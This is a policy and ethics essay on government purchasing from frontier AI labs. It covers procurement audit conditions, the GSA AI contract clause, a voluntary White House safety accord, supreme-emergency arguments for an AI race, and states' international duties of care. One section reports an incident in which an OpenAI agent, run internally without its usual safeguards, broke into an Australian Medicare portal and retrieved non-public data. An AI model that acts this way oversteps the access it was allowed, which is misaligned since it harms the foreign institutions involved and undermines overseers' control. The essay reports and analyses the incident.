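Green procurement sometimes changes markets well beyond the government's own purchases. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014) studied California cities that required new public buildings to meet LEED, a private green-building standard with outside certification. They compared about forty of these cities with similar cities that had no such rule. In the cities with the rule, private developers adopted LEED faster, although the rule did not apply to them, and more local building professionals gained LEED accreditation. Cities that adopt a green rule probably already have greener residents, which could explain some of the difference. Simcoe and Toffel tried to account for this by matching cities on characteristics such as environmental voting, and they also used a second method that looked for policy differences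 unrelated to local demand. Neither method can rule out the problem, but the result is fairly convincing.

Swedish research on cleaning contracts is less encouraging. Lundberg, Marklund, Strömbäck and colleagues (2015), in *Using Public Procurement to Implement Environmental Policy*, examined whether environmental criteria affected firms' decisions to bid and found a weak effect at best. A demanding criterion should keep some firms from bidding until they change how they work, so the result suggests that most firms either met the criteria already or did not take them seriously.

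Swedish public buyers had more success with food. The government had set a target that a quarter of public food purchases should be organic, and *How Green Public Procurement Can Drive Conversion of Farmland* (Lindström, Lundberg and Marklund, 2020) found that public purchases of organic food led farmers to convert land to organic production.

The cases differ in several ways, so any explanation is partly a guess. LEED and organic certification are demanding standards that outsiders check and suppliers can use with every customer. An architect who learned LEED for a new library could sell the same skill to a private developer, whereas a cleaning firm that met one council's list of approved detergents gained little it could sell elsewhere.

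An audit of AI labs could resemble LEED in this respect. Few people outside the labs know how to judge a lab's safety evidence, and regular government demand for audits would give more of them a reason to learn. Insurers, banks and foreign governments could then use the same auditors. But only a handful of labs train frontier models, while thousands of buildings are built each year. Those labs earn little of their revenue from governments and could refuse a burdensome condition. The Californian result is therefore better evidence that government demand would create competent auditors than that it would slow the labs down.

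### Conditions the United States already sets

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs federal agencies on spending and management, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about a person's benefits, it requires agencies to test the system beforehand, assess its likely effects and keep human oversight. M-25-22, which covers buying, directs agencies to prevent dependence on one vendor and to favour American products, and it limits vendors' use of government data to train models. Neither memorandum sets conditions for how carefully a lab develops its next model.

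The GSA turned M-25-22 into a contract clause. Its March 2026 draft included the any-lawful-use licence and stated that a model "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though GSA added that this did not oblige anyone to retrain a model. But the same draft would also have required vendors to report any change that weakened safety guardrails within seven days, and to make reasonable efforts to give agencies thirty days with a major new model before it replaced the old one.

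After industry objected, the June draft limited the licence to the purposes of each contract. Crowell & Moring note that it also let vendors withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets. At the end of September, GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy that contracting officers can use before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the changes since June and mentions no return of the broad licence. The clause took effect on 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies when an agency buys a product that handles government data and has a language model as a material feature, and a formal rulemaking will follow.

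Under the final clause, the government may test a model for safety, among other things, and suspend its use at any time. Vendors must still report weakened guardrails within seven days. They must also use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" their models to give accurate and objective answers. This last requirement is a useful precedent because it shows that GSA accepts that a customer may set conditions on how a lab trains a model. GSA has used them to promote accuracy and political neutrality, but has not asked whether the lab runs a serious risk of catastrophe.

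The clause also shows the danger of vague wording. Vendors worry about the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and feared that officials could use it to reject vendors they disliked. A condition requiring a lab to be "responsible" would invite the same abuse, and the Court of Justice's objection in *Max Havelaar* also applies to it.

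### The White House accord

The administration has asked labs for outside audits, but not as a condition of buying from them. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an AI safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

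The first deadlines, set on 3 December, require each company to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same by the end of the month. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The promises may still have some legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. Its chairman helps to lead the task force behind the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

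There is no sign that any federal purchase depends on the accord. GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic on 27 October, two months before the company was due to have an auditor. Perplexity was still on GSA's list in late November although it had not signed the accord, and the Pentagon went on excluding Anthropic, which had. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering binding rules, so it may yet connect safety and contracts. Companies seem to expect a connection. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August they were pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing".

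### An outside audit as a contract condition

A condition that made the connection might look like this:

> Before award, the bidder shall give the contracting officer an outside auditor's report on the bidder's latest assessment of catastrophic risk. The auditor shall have finished the report within the past six months and shall have seen the evidence behind the assessment. The report shall cover the model offered and any more capable model that the bidder has used to develop it. The bidder shall have no power to alter or withhold the auditor's findings.

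This asks for more than labs usually allow. METR's light October review of Anthropic's risk report would have failed on both access and independence.

The condition requires a report but not a favourable one. If a contract depended on the auditor's approval, labs would look for lenient auditors. METR's mixed verdict on Anthropic would also have been hard to turn into a pass or a fail. It is better to let the auditor speak freely and require the agency to justify in writing any purchase it makes despite serious criticism.

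At the exclusion stage, the agency would turn away any lab without a report. In Europe this would probably be unlawful, because a missing audit is not misconduct. An American contracting officer must decide whether a bidder is "responsible", which includes its record of integrity, but a missing audit is weak evidence about integrity. Exclusion is more suitable for a lab that lied to its auditor. Exclusion can also discourage candour. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that after the ruling for the Pentagon, contractors may be more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. Labs that expect officials to punish frankness will also write less frank risk reports.

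The specification is a better place for the audit requirement. The agency would define the product as a model that comes with an audit report, and reject any bid without one. The requirement is clearly linked to the purchase when it covers the model on sale, but the link is arguable for models that helped to build it. To verify compliance, the contracting officer would get the report directly from the auditor and ask what evidence the auditor saw and who paid for the audit. Losing bidders would help with enforcement, because they can protest that the winner's report did not meet the specification. Competitors could also protest that the requirement restricts competition more than the agency needs, so the agency should record its reasons for the requirement beforehand.

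Scoring is the weakest option. Suppose an agency gives up to 40 points for price and 10 for an audit, and two labs are otherwise equal. The cheapest bid gets all 40 price points, and a more expensive bid gets 40 times the lowest price divided by its own price.

| Bids | Audited lab's points | Unaudited lab's points |
|---|---|---|
| Audited $10 million, unaudited $8 million | 32 + 10 = 42 | 40 |
| Audited $10 million, unaudited $7 million | 28 + 10 = 38 | 40 |
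| Audited $10 million, unaudited $1 | about 0 + 10 = 10 | 40 |

A further $1 million discount is enough to cancel the audit's advantage. Labs have already sold to the government for a dollar, so a rich lab could easily cut its price enough to offset a scoring rule.

A performance term would keep the condition in force after the award by requiring the lab to supply a new report every year and before any major new model replaced the old one. GSA's clause already lets agencies suspend a model, so the main change would be to allow suspension for a missing report. The threat of suspension is credible only if staff can switch to another model quickly. If the lab knowingly lied about compliance to get paid, the False Claims Act would let the government recover up to three times its losses.

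Many agencies buy a lab's model inside another company's product, which makes enforcement harder. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and accepted its AI provider's terms with a click. That company cannot make a frontier lab disclose its records. GSA would have to get the report directly from the lab once and let every agency and reseller rely on it.

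The specification and the performance term work best together, because the first keeps an unaudited lab from winning and the second stops a lab from treating one report as permission for every later model. The cost should be modest, since the six companies have already promised to hire auditors. GSA could start by asking each lab on its list for the first report from its auditor. The request would cost almost nothing, though the report would meet the condition only if the auditor had enough access and independence.

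## National-security necessity and supreme emergency as justifications

A government that buys from frontier AI labs without asking for an audit can argue that its rivals are building the same technology, so it must not slow its own suppliers down. If this defence succeeds, the charge of complicity is much weaker. Perhaps the labs do no wrong by racing, because somebody has to stay ahead of a dangerous rival. Or perhaps they do wrong, but the state is justified in helping them anyway, as an aid agency can be justified in paying a militia to let a food convoy through.

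### The argument for funding national labs

The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), also known as the AI Action Plan, calls securing "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance in AI "a national security imperative". David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, said the country "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had gone further in 2024 by recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

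These statements mostly assert that America must win. A fuller argument would go like this. AI much more capable than today's could give one state a decisive military advantage. China will try to build it whatever the United States does, so American restraint would not remove the danger of a catastrophe and might only change who causes it. An authoritarian government that built it first could dominate other countries and might take less care than American labs do. The United States therefore needs strong labs at home and armed forces that know how to use their models, and buying from the labs helps secure both. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended a similar position in 2024 under the heading "The free world must prevail". Someone who holds this position can admit that the race is dangerous and still think losing would be more dangerous.

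### Prudence, lesser evil and emergency

An official who appeals to national security might mean that the spending is prudent, that it is a justified lesser evil, or that it responds to a supreme emergency. These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

Spending is prudent if it serves the country's interests at a reasonable price. A health department that buys a model to find flaws in hospital software before attackers do is probably prudent. But prudence doesn't settle whether the buyer may endanger other people, since a factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river also serves its own interests.

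Those who defend the spending as a lesser evil admit that it helps endanger people who never agreed to the risk, but claim that refusing to spend would be much worse. The Pentagon makes a claim of this kind in its AI strategy memorandum, where it ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment. To support that claim, it would have to compare the two dangers and count foreigners' lives as well as American ones.

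Supreme emergency is a much stronger claim. The political theorist Michael Walzer took the phrase from Churchill and used it for a danger so grave and so near that a state may deliberately kill innocent people to survive it. Neither the labs nor the agencies that pay them intend to kill anyone, so a defender could say that the spending needs only the lesser-evil justification. Even the ordinary rules of war let an army endanger some civilians as a side effect of attacking a military target. This reply is fair if the defender is willing to weigh the risk, but someone who says that America must win regardless of the risk is claiming a supreme emergency.

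### Walzer's two tests

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argues that a supreme emergency exists only when a danger is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind", such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. The loss of a province or the humiliation of a government is not enough. Even then, a state may not attack the innocent while it has another way to fight and win.

Walzer's example is Britain in the two years after the fall of France in 1940. He holds that a Nazi victory would have been an immeasurable evil, and at the time it seemed near. Bomber Command was Britain's only means of attacking Germany, but its planes could fly effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that reached and attacked their targets dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. To bomb Germany at all, Britain had to bomb cities. Walzer concludes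 that if this was needed to keep a real chance of defeating Hitler, Britain's leaders had to "wager this determinate crime" against the greater evil.

The permission soon expired, since Churchill himself observed in July 1942 that Russian resistance and America's entry into the war had opened other ways to win. The raids went on until 1945, and Walzer thinks most of the German civilians they killed died without moral justification.

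Walzer argues that leaders who act rightly in an emergency are still guilty, because the people they killed had a right to live. After the war, Britain did not give Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, the peerage that other well-known commanders received. Walzer sees this snub as an awkward way of reaffirming the rule Harris had broken, and would have preferred Churchill to tell the country about the moral wrong done for its survival. By this standard, a government that believes it must help labs endanger the world should say so with regret, which is hard to reconcile with GSA's cheerful announcements about winning the global AI race.

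### The objections of Coady and Statman

*Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (Primoratz, 2011) sets out the philosopher C. A. J. Coady's objection that Walzer's supreme emergency exemption favours states. A rebel movement may also represent a threatened people, so it might have as good a claim to the exemption as a state. If rebels can have it, a huge corporation on which many people depend for a living might qualify too. The exemption is persuasive because it is rare, so it becomes less persuasive as more groups can claim it. Coady concludes that nobody should have it.

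The example of the corporation is less far-fetched now. A lab that says it must stay at the frontier because a worse developer would otherwise lead makes much the same argument as the state. A Chinese official could make it too. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether an enemy could also invoke supreme emergency. If Washington may risk a catastrophe because it fears Beijing, Beijing may do so out of fear of Washington, and each then has more to fear.

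Primoratz still allows an exemption, but only to prevent the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land. On this view, the loss of political independence is deplorable but does not justify an exemption. Chinese leadership of the world would not justify one either, unless it brought something like genocide.

*Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* (Benbaji, 2010) reports Daniel Statman's view that the exemption cannot be justified as the choice of a lesser evil. Suppose a large state is about to exterminate a small, decent one, which can save itself only by killing more innocent people than it has citizens. Most people who accept the exemption would let the small state do this, although more people would die. Statman also rejects self-defence as the justification, although it seems to fit better. A victim may kill ten attackers to save one life, and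 self-defence would also explain why the United States may not deflect an asteroid from New York onto Libya, since the Libyans are not attacking anyone. His objection is that most citizens of the aggressor state, and certainly its children, are not responsible for the threat.

Benbaji defends the lesser-evil reading by arguing that murder is worse when the killer acts on a belief that the victims have no moral worth. The small state may then be preventing the greater evil even if it kills more people. This supports Walzer's argument about the Nazis, but it would help justify an AI race only if the rival meant to do something comparable.

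The risk from an AI race resembles the asteroid case. A farmer in Peru and a child in Shanghai threaten nobody, yet an American attempt to outrun China exposes both to whatever chance of catastrophe it adds. Americans would share this danger, whereas New York would escape the asteroid. That makes the risk less unfair, but it also weakens the supreme-emergency excuse. Walzer lets leaders break the rules because they cannot sacrifice their own people, and a government that adds to that risk is endangering those same people.

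### How grave and how near the danger is

If a hostile state could use superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to conquer the world, the danger would be as grave as Walzer's idea of supreme emergency requires. It is uncertain whether any state could do this. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, while others think spying would make any lead short-lived. Losing customers or prestige to Chinese labs would not be nearly grave enough.

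Estimates of China's lag vary, partly because they measure different things. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 per cent. But in late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A small gap in test scores is compatible with a lag of several months, and we can infer little about unreleased models from either figure. China also has more companies competing, with dozens of strong labs against three American frontier champions by Gul's (2026) count in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat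 than any single lab*.

The contest is fairly close, but that does not make disaster imminent. A Chinese lab could soon top every public ranking without its government being able to conquer another country. Officials may easily mistake a close contest for an imminent disaster. Primoratz cites Stephen Nathanson's observation that many Americans would have called the situation after September 11 a supreme emergency, though the attacks fell far short of Walzer's standard.

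Walzer's chapter on nuclear weapons gives defenders of AI spending more support. He thought that a country without the bomb had no defence against an enemy willing to use it, so supreme emergency had become a "permanent condition". Someone could argue the same about superintelligence, because once a rival was about to have it, it would be too late to start building. This is a good reason to relax the requirement that the danger be imminent. But Walzer tolerated nuclear deterrence because it threatens an evil in order to avoid doing it, and because it had so far been bloodless. Racing to build AI is different because labs impose the risk as they build, whether or not anyone ever threatens to use the result.

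### Alternatives to racing

Walzer says leaders must not gamble on committing a crime if there is even a reasonable chance of another way. Two strategy papers from 2025 suggest that another way may exist.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. Major powers can already threaten to sabotage one another's most destabilizing AI projects, for example by cyberattack, and the paper proposes building a stable system on that threat, in contrast to calls to seize a monopoly through superintelligence. If this is right, a state can be safe without winning the AI race, because it can stop a rival from winning, and its own bid for a monopoly would invite sabotage. The strategy still supports some spending on AI, since a state needs strong cyber forces and good intelligence to make the threat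 believable. It could also go badly wrong if a government misread a rival's project or answered sabotage with missiles.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions used to justify racing are reasons against it. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. On those assumptions, the paper argues, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy. For instance, a state that expects permanent defeat has a reason to attack while it still can.

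They also argue that the contest is a trust dilemma, where each side would prefer mutual restraint if it could trust the other, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing no matter what the other does. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 1 |

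Racing alone is worth only 3 here, because the winner might lose control of what it built. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. The state does better to hold back when *p* is above one half. Inspections could raise *p*, and boasts about winning the race would lower it.

If racing alone were worth 5, the state would do better to race whatever the value of *p*. Much therefore depends on whether leaders think they could control the AI if they won. Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, suggests he would choose the higher number.

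Work from 2026 mostly sides with Katzke and Futerman. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve safety alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. They also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, which would make any agreement harder to check.

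Washington can also try to slow China down. Ahmed lists export controls among the pressures on Chinese labs, along with a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Chan and Castillo (2026) report in *As the world debates the risks of AI* that China has been catching up rapidly despite the restrictions, and they quote Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile". Neither these alternatives nor racing is sure to work.

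### Whether the spending would work, and at what cost

The small size of the purchases weakens the claim that they are necessary. The ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon agreement is about 0.15 per cent of the company's recent revenue. A defender cannot say both that this money is too small to speed up the race and that the country needs to spend it to win. The best reply is that the Pentagon buys AI to use it, not to fund the next model. That is probably true of much of the spending, but it turns the defence back into a claim that the purchases are prudent rather than necessary.

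A much larger programme might help American labs lead, but it might also help their rivals, since a Chinese lab that trains its models by distillation gets better training data whenever American models improve.

Suppose the programme works, though. Let *r* be the amount it adds to the chance of human extinction, *d* the amount it takes off the chance of domination by a rival, and *b* how bad domination would be compared with extinction, on a scale from 0 to 1. The programme is the lesser evil only if *d* × *b* is greater than *r*. If it cut the chance of domination from 10 to 9 per cent, and domination were a tenth as bad as extinction, *d* × *b* would be 0.001, so the programme would be justified only if it added less than one in a thousand to the chance of extinction. A small contract must meet the same condition, because dividing both *r* and *d* by a thousand does not change whether *d*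 × *b* is greater than *r*.

Nobody knows these numbers, and people will reasonably disagree about *b*. Someone in Taiwan may put it high, while the Peruvian farmer, who might live much the same under American or Chinese leadership, may put it near zero and object to almost any *r*. In a later preface, Walzer rejects hopeful estimates of the harm the 2003 invasion of Iraq would cause, because we are not "morally allowed" such optimism about risks we impose on other people. By that standard, a government should use a cautious estimate of *r*. METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment, which is a reason to set *r* higher than the labs would.

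The race may also produce the danger meant to justify it. Walzer makes a similar criticism of the bombing of Hiroshima. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, said the bomb prevented a far greater slaughter, but much of that slaughter would have come from America's own firebombing and its demand for unconditional surrender. Walzer therefore thinks the Americans first owed Japan "an experiment in negotiation". Rendall and colleagues believe China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an all-out American effort could persuade it to start. China has its own reasons to build advanced AI, so American restraint might fail, but a government that has not tried restraint can hardly claim necessity.

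### The atomic bomb project

The commission's call for a new Manhattan Project can be compared with the case for the original. Many of the scientists who pressed President Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb were refugees from Europe who feared that Hitler would get one first. Walzer thinks they acted out of "deep moral anxiety". Their case was about as good as such a case can be, since the enemy was monstrous, the war had begun and they could not know how far the Germans had got.

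The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its own bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he was the only scientist to quit for moral reasons.

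Rotblat later asked why the others had stayed. Most often they told him that they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that the majority were content to let others decide how to use their work. The United States dropped the bomb on Japan, which the scientists had not built it to deter. Einstein said that if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb, he "would never have lifted a finger".

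Fear of Germany was a good reason to start the Manhattan Project, but by the time that fear had gone, the project had money, staff and new purposes. State support for AI could outlast its justification in the same way, and the end of the emergency would probably be harder to notice. Germany had given up on building a bomb, whereas Chinese labs are plainly making progress, so there may never be a day when everyone can see that the danger has passed. A government that relies on the security argument should therefore say in advance what would make it stop, such as a Chinese halt that inspectors could confirm. It should also let people inside the programme say openly when they think that point has been reached. When Rotblat left Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there forbade him to tell his colleagues why, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland.

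## What a state that funds AI owes to other nations

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

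OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach for nine days.

The damage was slight, since the portal held aggregate figures on health spending and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. But according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), this was one of at least four breaches of Australian government websites. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the data had not been behind "a particularly high fence", but that nobody had asked the agent to climb it. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department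 website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complaining that OpenAI took "way too long" to report the breach.

OpenAI apologized within a week of Albanese's announcement. It promised money for cyber defences and a local task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized again to members of parliament in October, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

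The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and argued that regulation should counter the market's incentives to develop capable systems quickly. The government accepted all 18 recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalize labs for refusing independent checks or reporting incidents late. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

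OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the breach "during internal training and evaluation", so it came from developing AI, not from a customer's use of it. No public evidence connects that work to an American government contract, but the United States was one of OpenAI's customers at the time. Does being a customer make the United States answerable to Australia?

### Whether a lab's conduct counts as the state's

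A state commits a wrong under international law only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Lawyers generally regard these rules as binding on states under customary law, even though the document is not a treaty.

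Article 4 attributes to a state the acts of its organs, which include its ministries, armed forces and regional governments. A purchase by Utah is therefore an act of the United States, and so is a purchase by the Pentagon, but this doesn't extend to what the lab does. To attribute the lab's own conduct to the United States under this article, Australia would have to show that the lab was in effect a state organ. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, accepts this only where a private body depends completely on the state. A lab does not depend completely on the state if it earns a tiny part of its revenue from the Pentagon and can refuse the Pentagon's terms, as Anthropic did.

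Article 5 covers private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they exercise it. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when its officers arrest someone, but not when it sells a ticket. If a law authorized a lab to decide benefit claims, article 5 might cover those decisions. Training a general model for the world market is much more like selling tickets than making arrests.

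Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the ICJ held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, although it had helped to finance, train, equip and supply them. Even "preponderant or decisive" participation was not enough without proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

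A war crimes tribunal proposed a looser test in *Tadić* (1999), under which overall control of an organized armed group was enough. The ICJ declined to adopt it in *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), kept to the effective control test, and found that the massacre at Srebrenica was not attributable to Serbia.

An ordinary AI contract falls far short of effective control. Even a government that paid for all of a lab's training would probably not be responsible for an agent's break-in if the lab decided how to train and test the agent. But if officials told the lab to test the agent on foreign government websites, that instruction could make the break-in attributable to the state, however small the contract.

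A state that does not control a lab does not become responsible for the lab's conduct just by praising it in public. Under article 11, a state can become responsible for private conduct by acknowledging and adopting it as its own. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and Iran became responsible for the occupation when its leaders approved it and decided to keep it going. In its announcements about winning the AI race, GSA expresses approval of the labs but does not adopt their conduct as the government's own.

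The articles also include a rule on complicity, article 16, but it covers only a state that helps another state do wrong. It does not cover a state that helps a company, so for AI labs the articles have no close counterpart to the philosophical accounts of complicity.

However, the states in both ICJ cases were responsible for their own conduct. The United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by arming and funding the contras, and Serbia had failed in its duty to try to prevent genocide. Australia would have a better case if it argued that the United States itself had failed to take enough care over a dangerous industry.

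### The duty to take care

The duty to prevent harm across borders goes back to a dispute about a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide damaged crops and trees in Washington State. A private company owned the smelter, but in 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that Canada was responsible under international law for the company's conduct. The tribunal said that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another. It also required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury, which is hard to produce for a catastrophe that has not happened.

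*Corfu Channel* (1949) concerned two British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice did not decide who had laid the mines. It held that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. A government that knew an AI agent from one of its labs had breached a foreign health system, and said nothing, would be in a similar position to Albania. If the government did not know, the injured country's case would be weaker, because the court refused to infer knowledge from control of territory alone.

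This gives governments a reason not to ask what their labs are doing. Later cases partly address the problem by requiring states to look for risks in advance. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorized two mills on a river the countries share. The ICJ found that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution, but that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify Argentina before authorizing the mills. It also said that a state must assess a project's environmental impact beforehand if the project may cause significant harm across a border. A state can therefore breach its duties without anyone proving damage, which makes the case more useful than *Trail Smelter* for thinking about race risk.

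The International Law Commission's other articles of 2001, on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities, fit the risks of an AI race even better. They define risk to include a "low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", and labs' own risk reports describe roughly this kind of danger. Under the articles, states should require prior authorization for these activities, assess the risks, and notify and consult the countries that might be affected.

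But these articles have never become a treaty, and they apply only to harm caused through "physical consequences". Copying a table of health statistics probably does not qualify, though an epidemic caused with AI's help might. The Medicare breach probably would not count as significant harm either, since Albanese himself called its direct implications "minor".

States still disagree about whether the duty applies to computers as a binding rule. In 2015 a group of UN experts, including an American, agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but they presented this as a voluntary norm.

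All these duties depend mainly on where an activity happens and who controls it, not on who buys the product. If the United States cancelled every AI contract, it would still owe Australia the same basic care, because the labs would remain under US jurisdiction. Peru would not acquire that duty by buying ChatGPT for its ministries.

### The climate opinion and subsidies

The International Court of Justice gave its fullest recent account of due diligence in its advisory opinion on climate change, delivered in July 2025 after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The opinion does not bind states, but the judges adopted it unanimously.

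The court held that the duty to prevent harm covers cumulative, worldwide problems as well as direct damage across a border, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct damage. According to the text published by the United Nations, states must use "all means reasonably available to them" to prevent harm, though they do not have to succeed. They must take precautions, assess risks, notify and consult other states where appropriate, and enforce their rules with some vigilance. More capable states have to do more. For climate change, the court called the standard "stringent".

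States owe these duties to the international community as a whole (Gilbert + Tobin, *A landmark climate verdict*). Countries harmed by climate change may also be entitled to reparations (Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere, *ICJ*, 2025).

Climate Action's *International Court of Justice Issues Landmark Climate Ruling* (2025) reports that states' climate obligations extend to fossil fuel production and subsidies. The court was more careful, saying that a state's failure to take appropriate action against emissions, including through subsidies, "may constitute an internationally wrongful act". The wrong is the state's lack of care, which granting a subsidy can demonstrate. The court also made clear that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters even if their emissions are not attributable to it.

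AI has some of the same features. Private companies create the danger, a catastrophe could reach every country, and the government that should regulate the companies also supports them. If the opinion's reasoning applies to AI, a state cannot defend itself simply by saying that the labs are private.

But AI differs from climate change in important ways. The court could rely on a scientific consensus about emissions, and it called the risk to the climate "indisputably established". Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and METR's best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low. The court was also interpreting environmental law supported by detailed climate treaties, and no comparable treaty exists for frontier AI.

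A purchase also differs somewhat from a subsidy, because a ministry that pays for a chatbot gets a service in return. A tax break for drilling makes drilling cheaper whether or not the government wants any oil. Under the one-dollar deals, the labs were subsidizing the government. Tax breaks for data centres or loan guarantees for labs would be closer to the subsidies the court had in mind.

The analogy suggests that a government's AI purchases affect how much care other countries can reasonably expect from it, though it does not show that the purchases are unlawful. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the ICJ measured Serbia's duty partly by its influence over the killers and its awareness of the danger. Through its contracts, the Pentagon gets forecasts of the labs' risks, access to their engineers and some power to set terms. Other countries can expect a government with these advantages to use them.

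American precautions look weak by the standard of the climate opinion. The White House accord on audits is only voluntary, yet the Commerce Department showed that the government had stronger means when it restricted two Anthropic models in June. A defender could reply that those restrictions show the government is being vigilant, and that it needs time to regulate a new technology.

No court is likely to settle the matter. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, during the *Nicaragua* case, and Australia would hesitate to sue its most important ally. The Straits Times reports that Washington had already condemned Australia's planned online safety rules as "censorship".

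### Necessity as a legal defence

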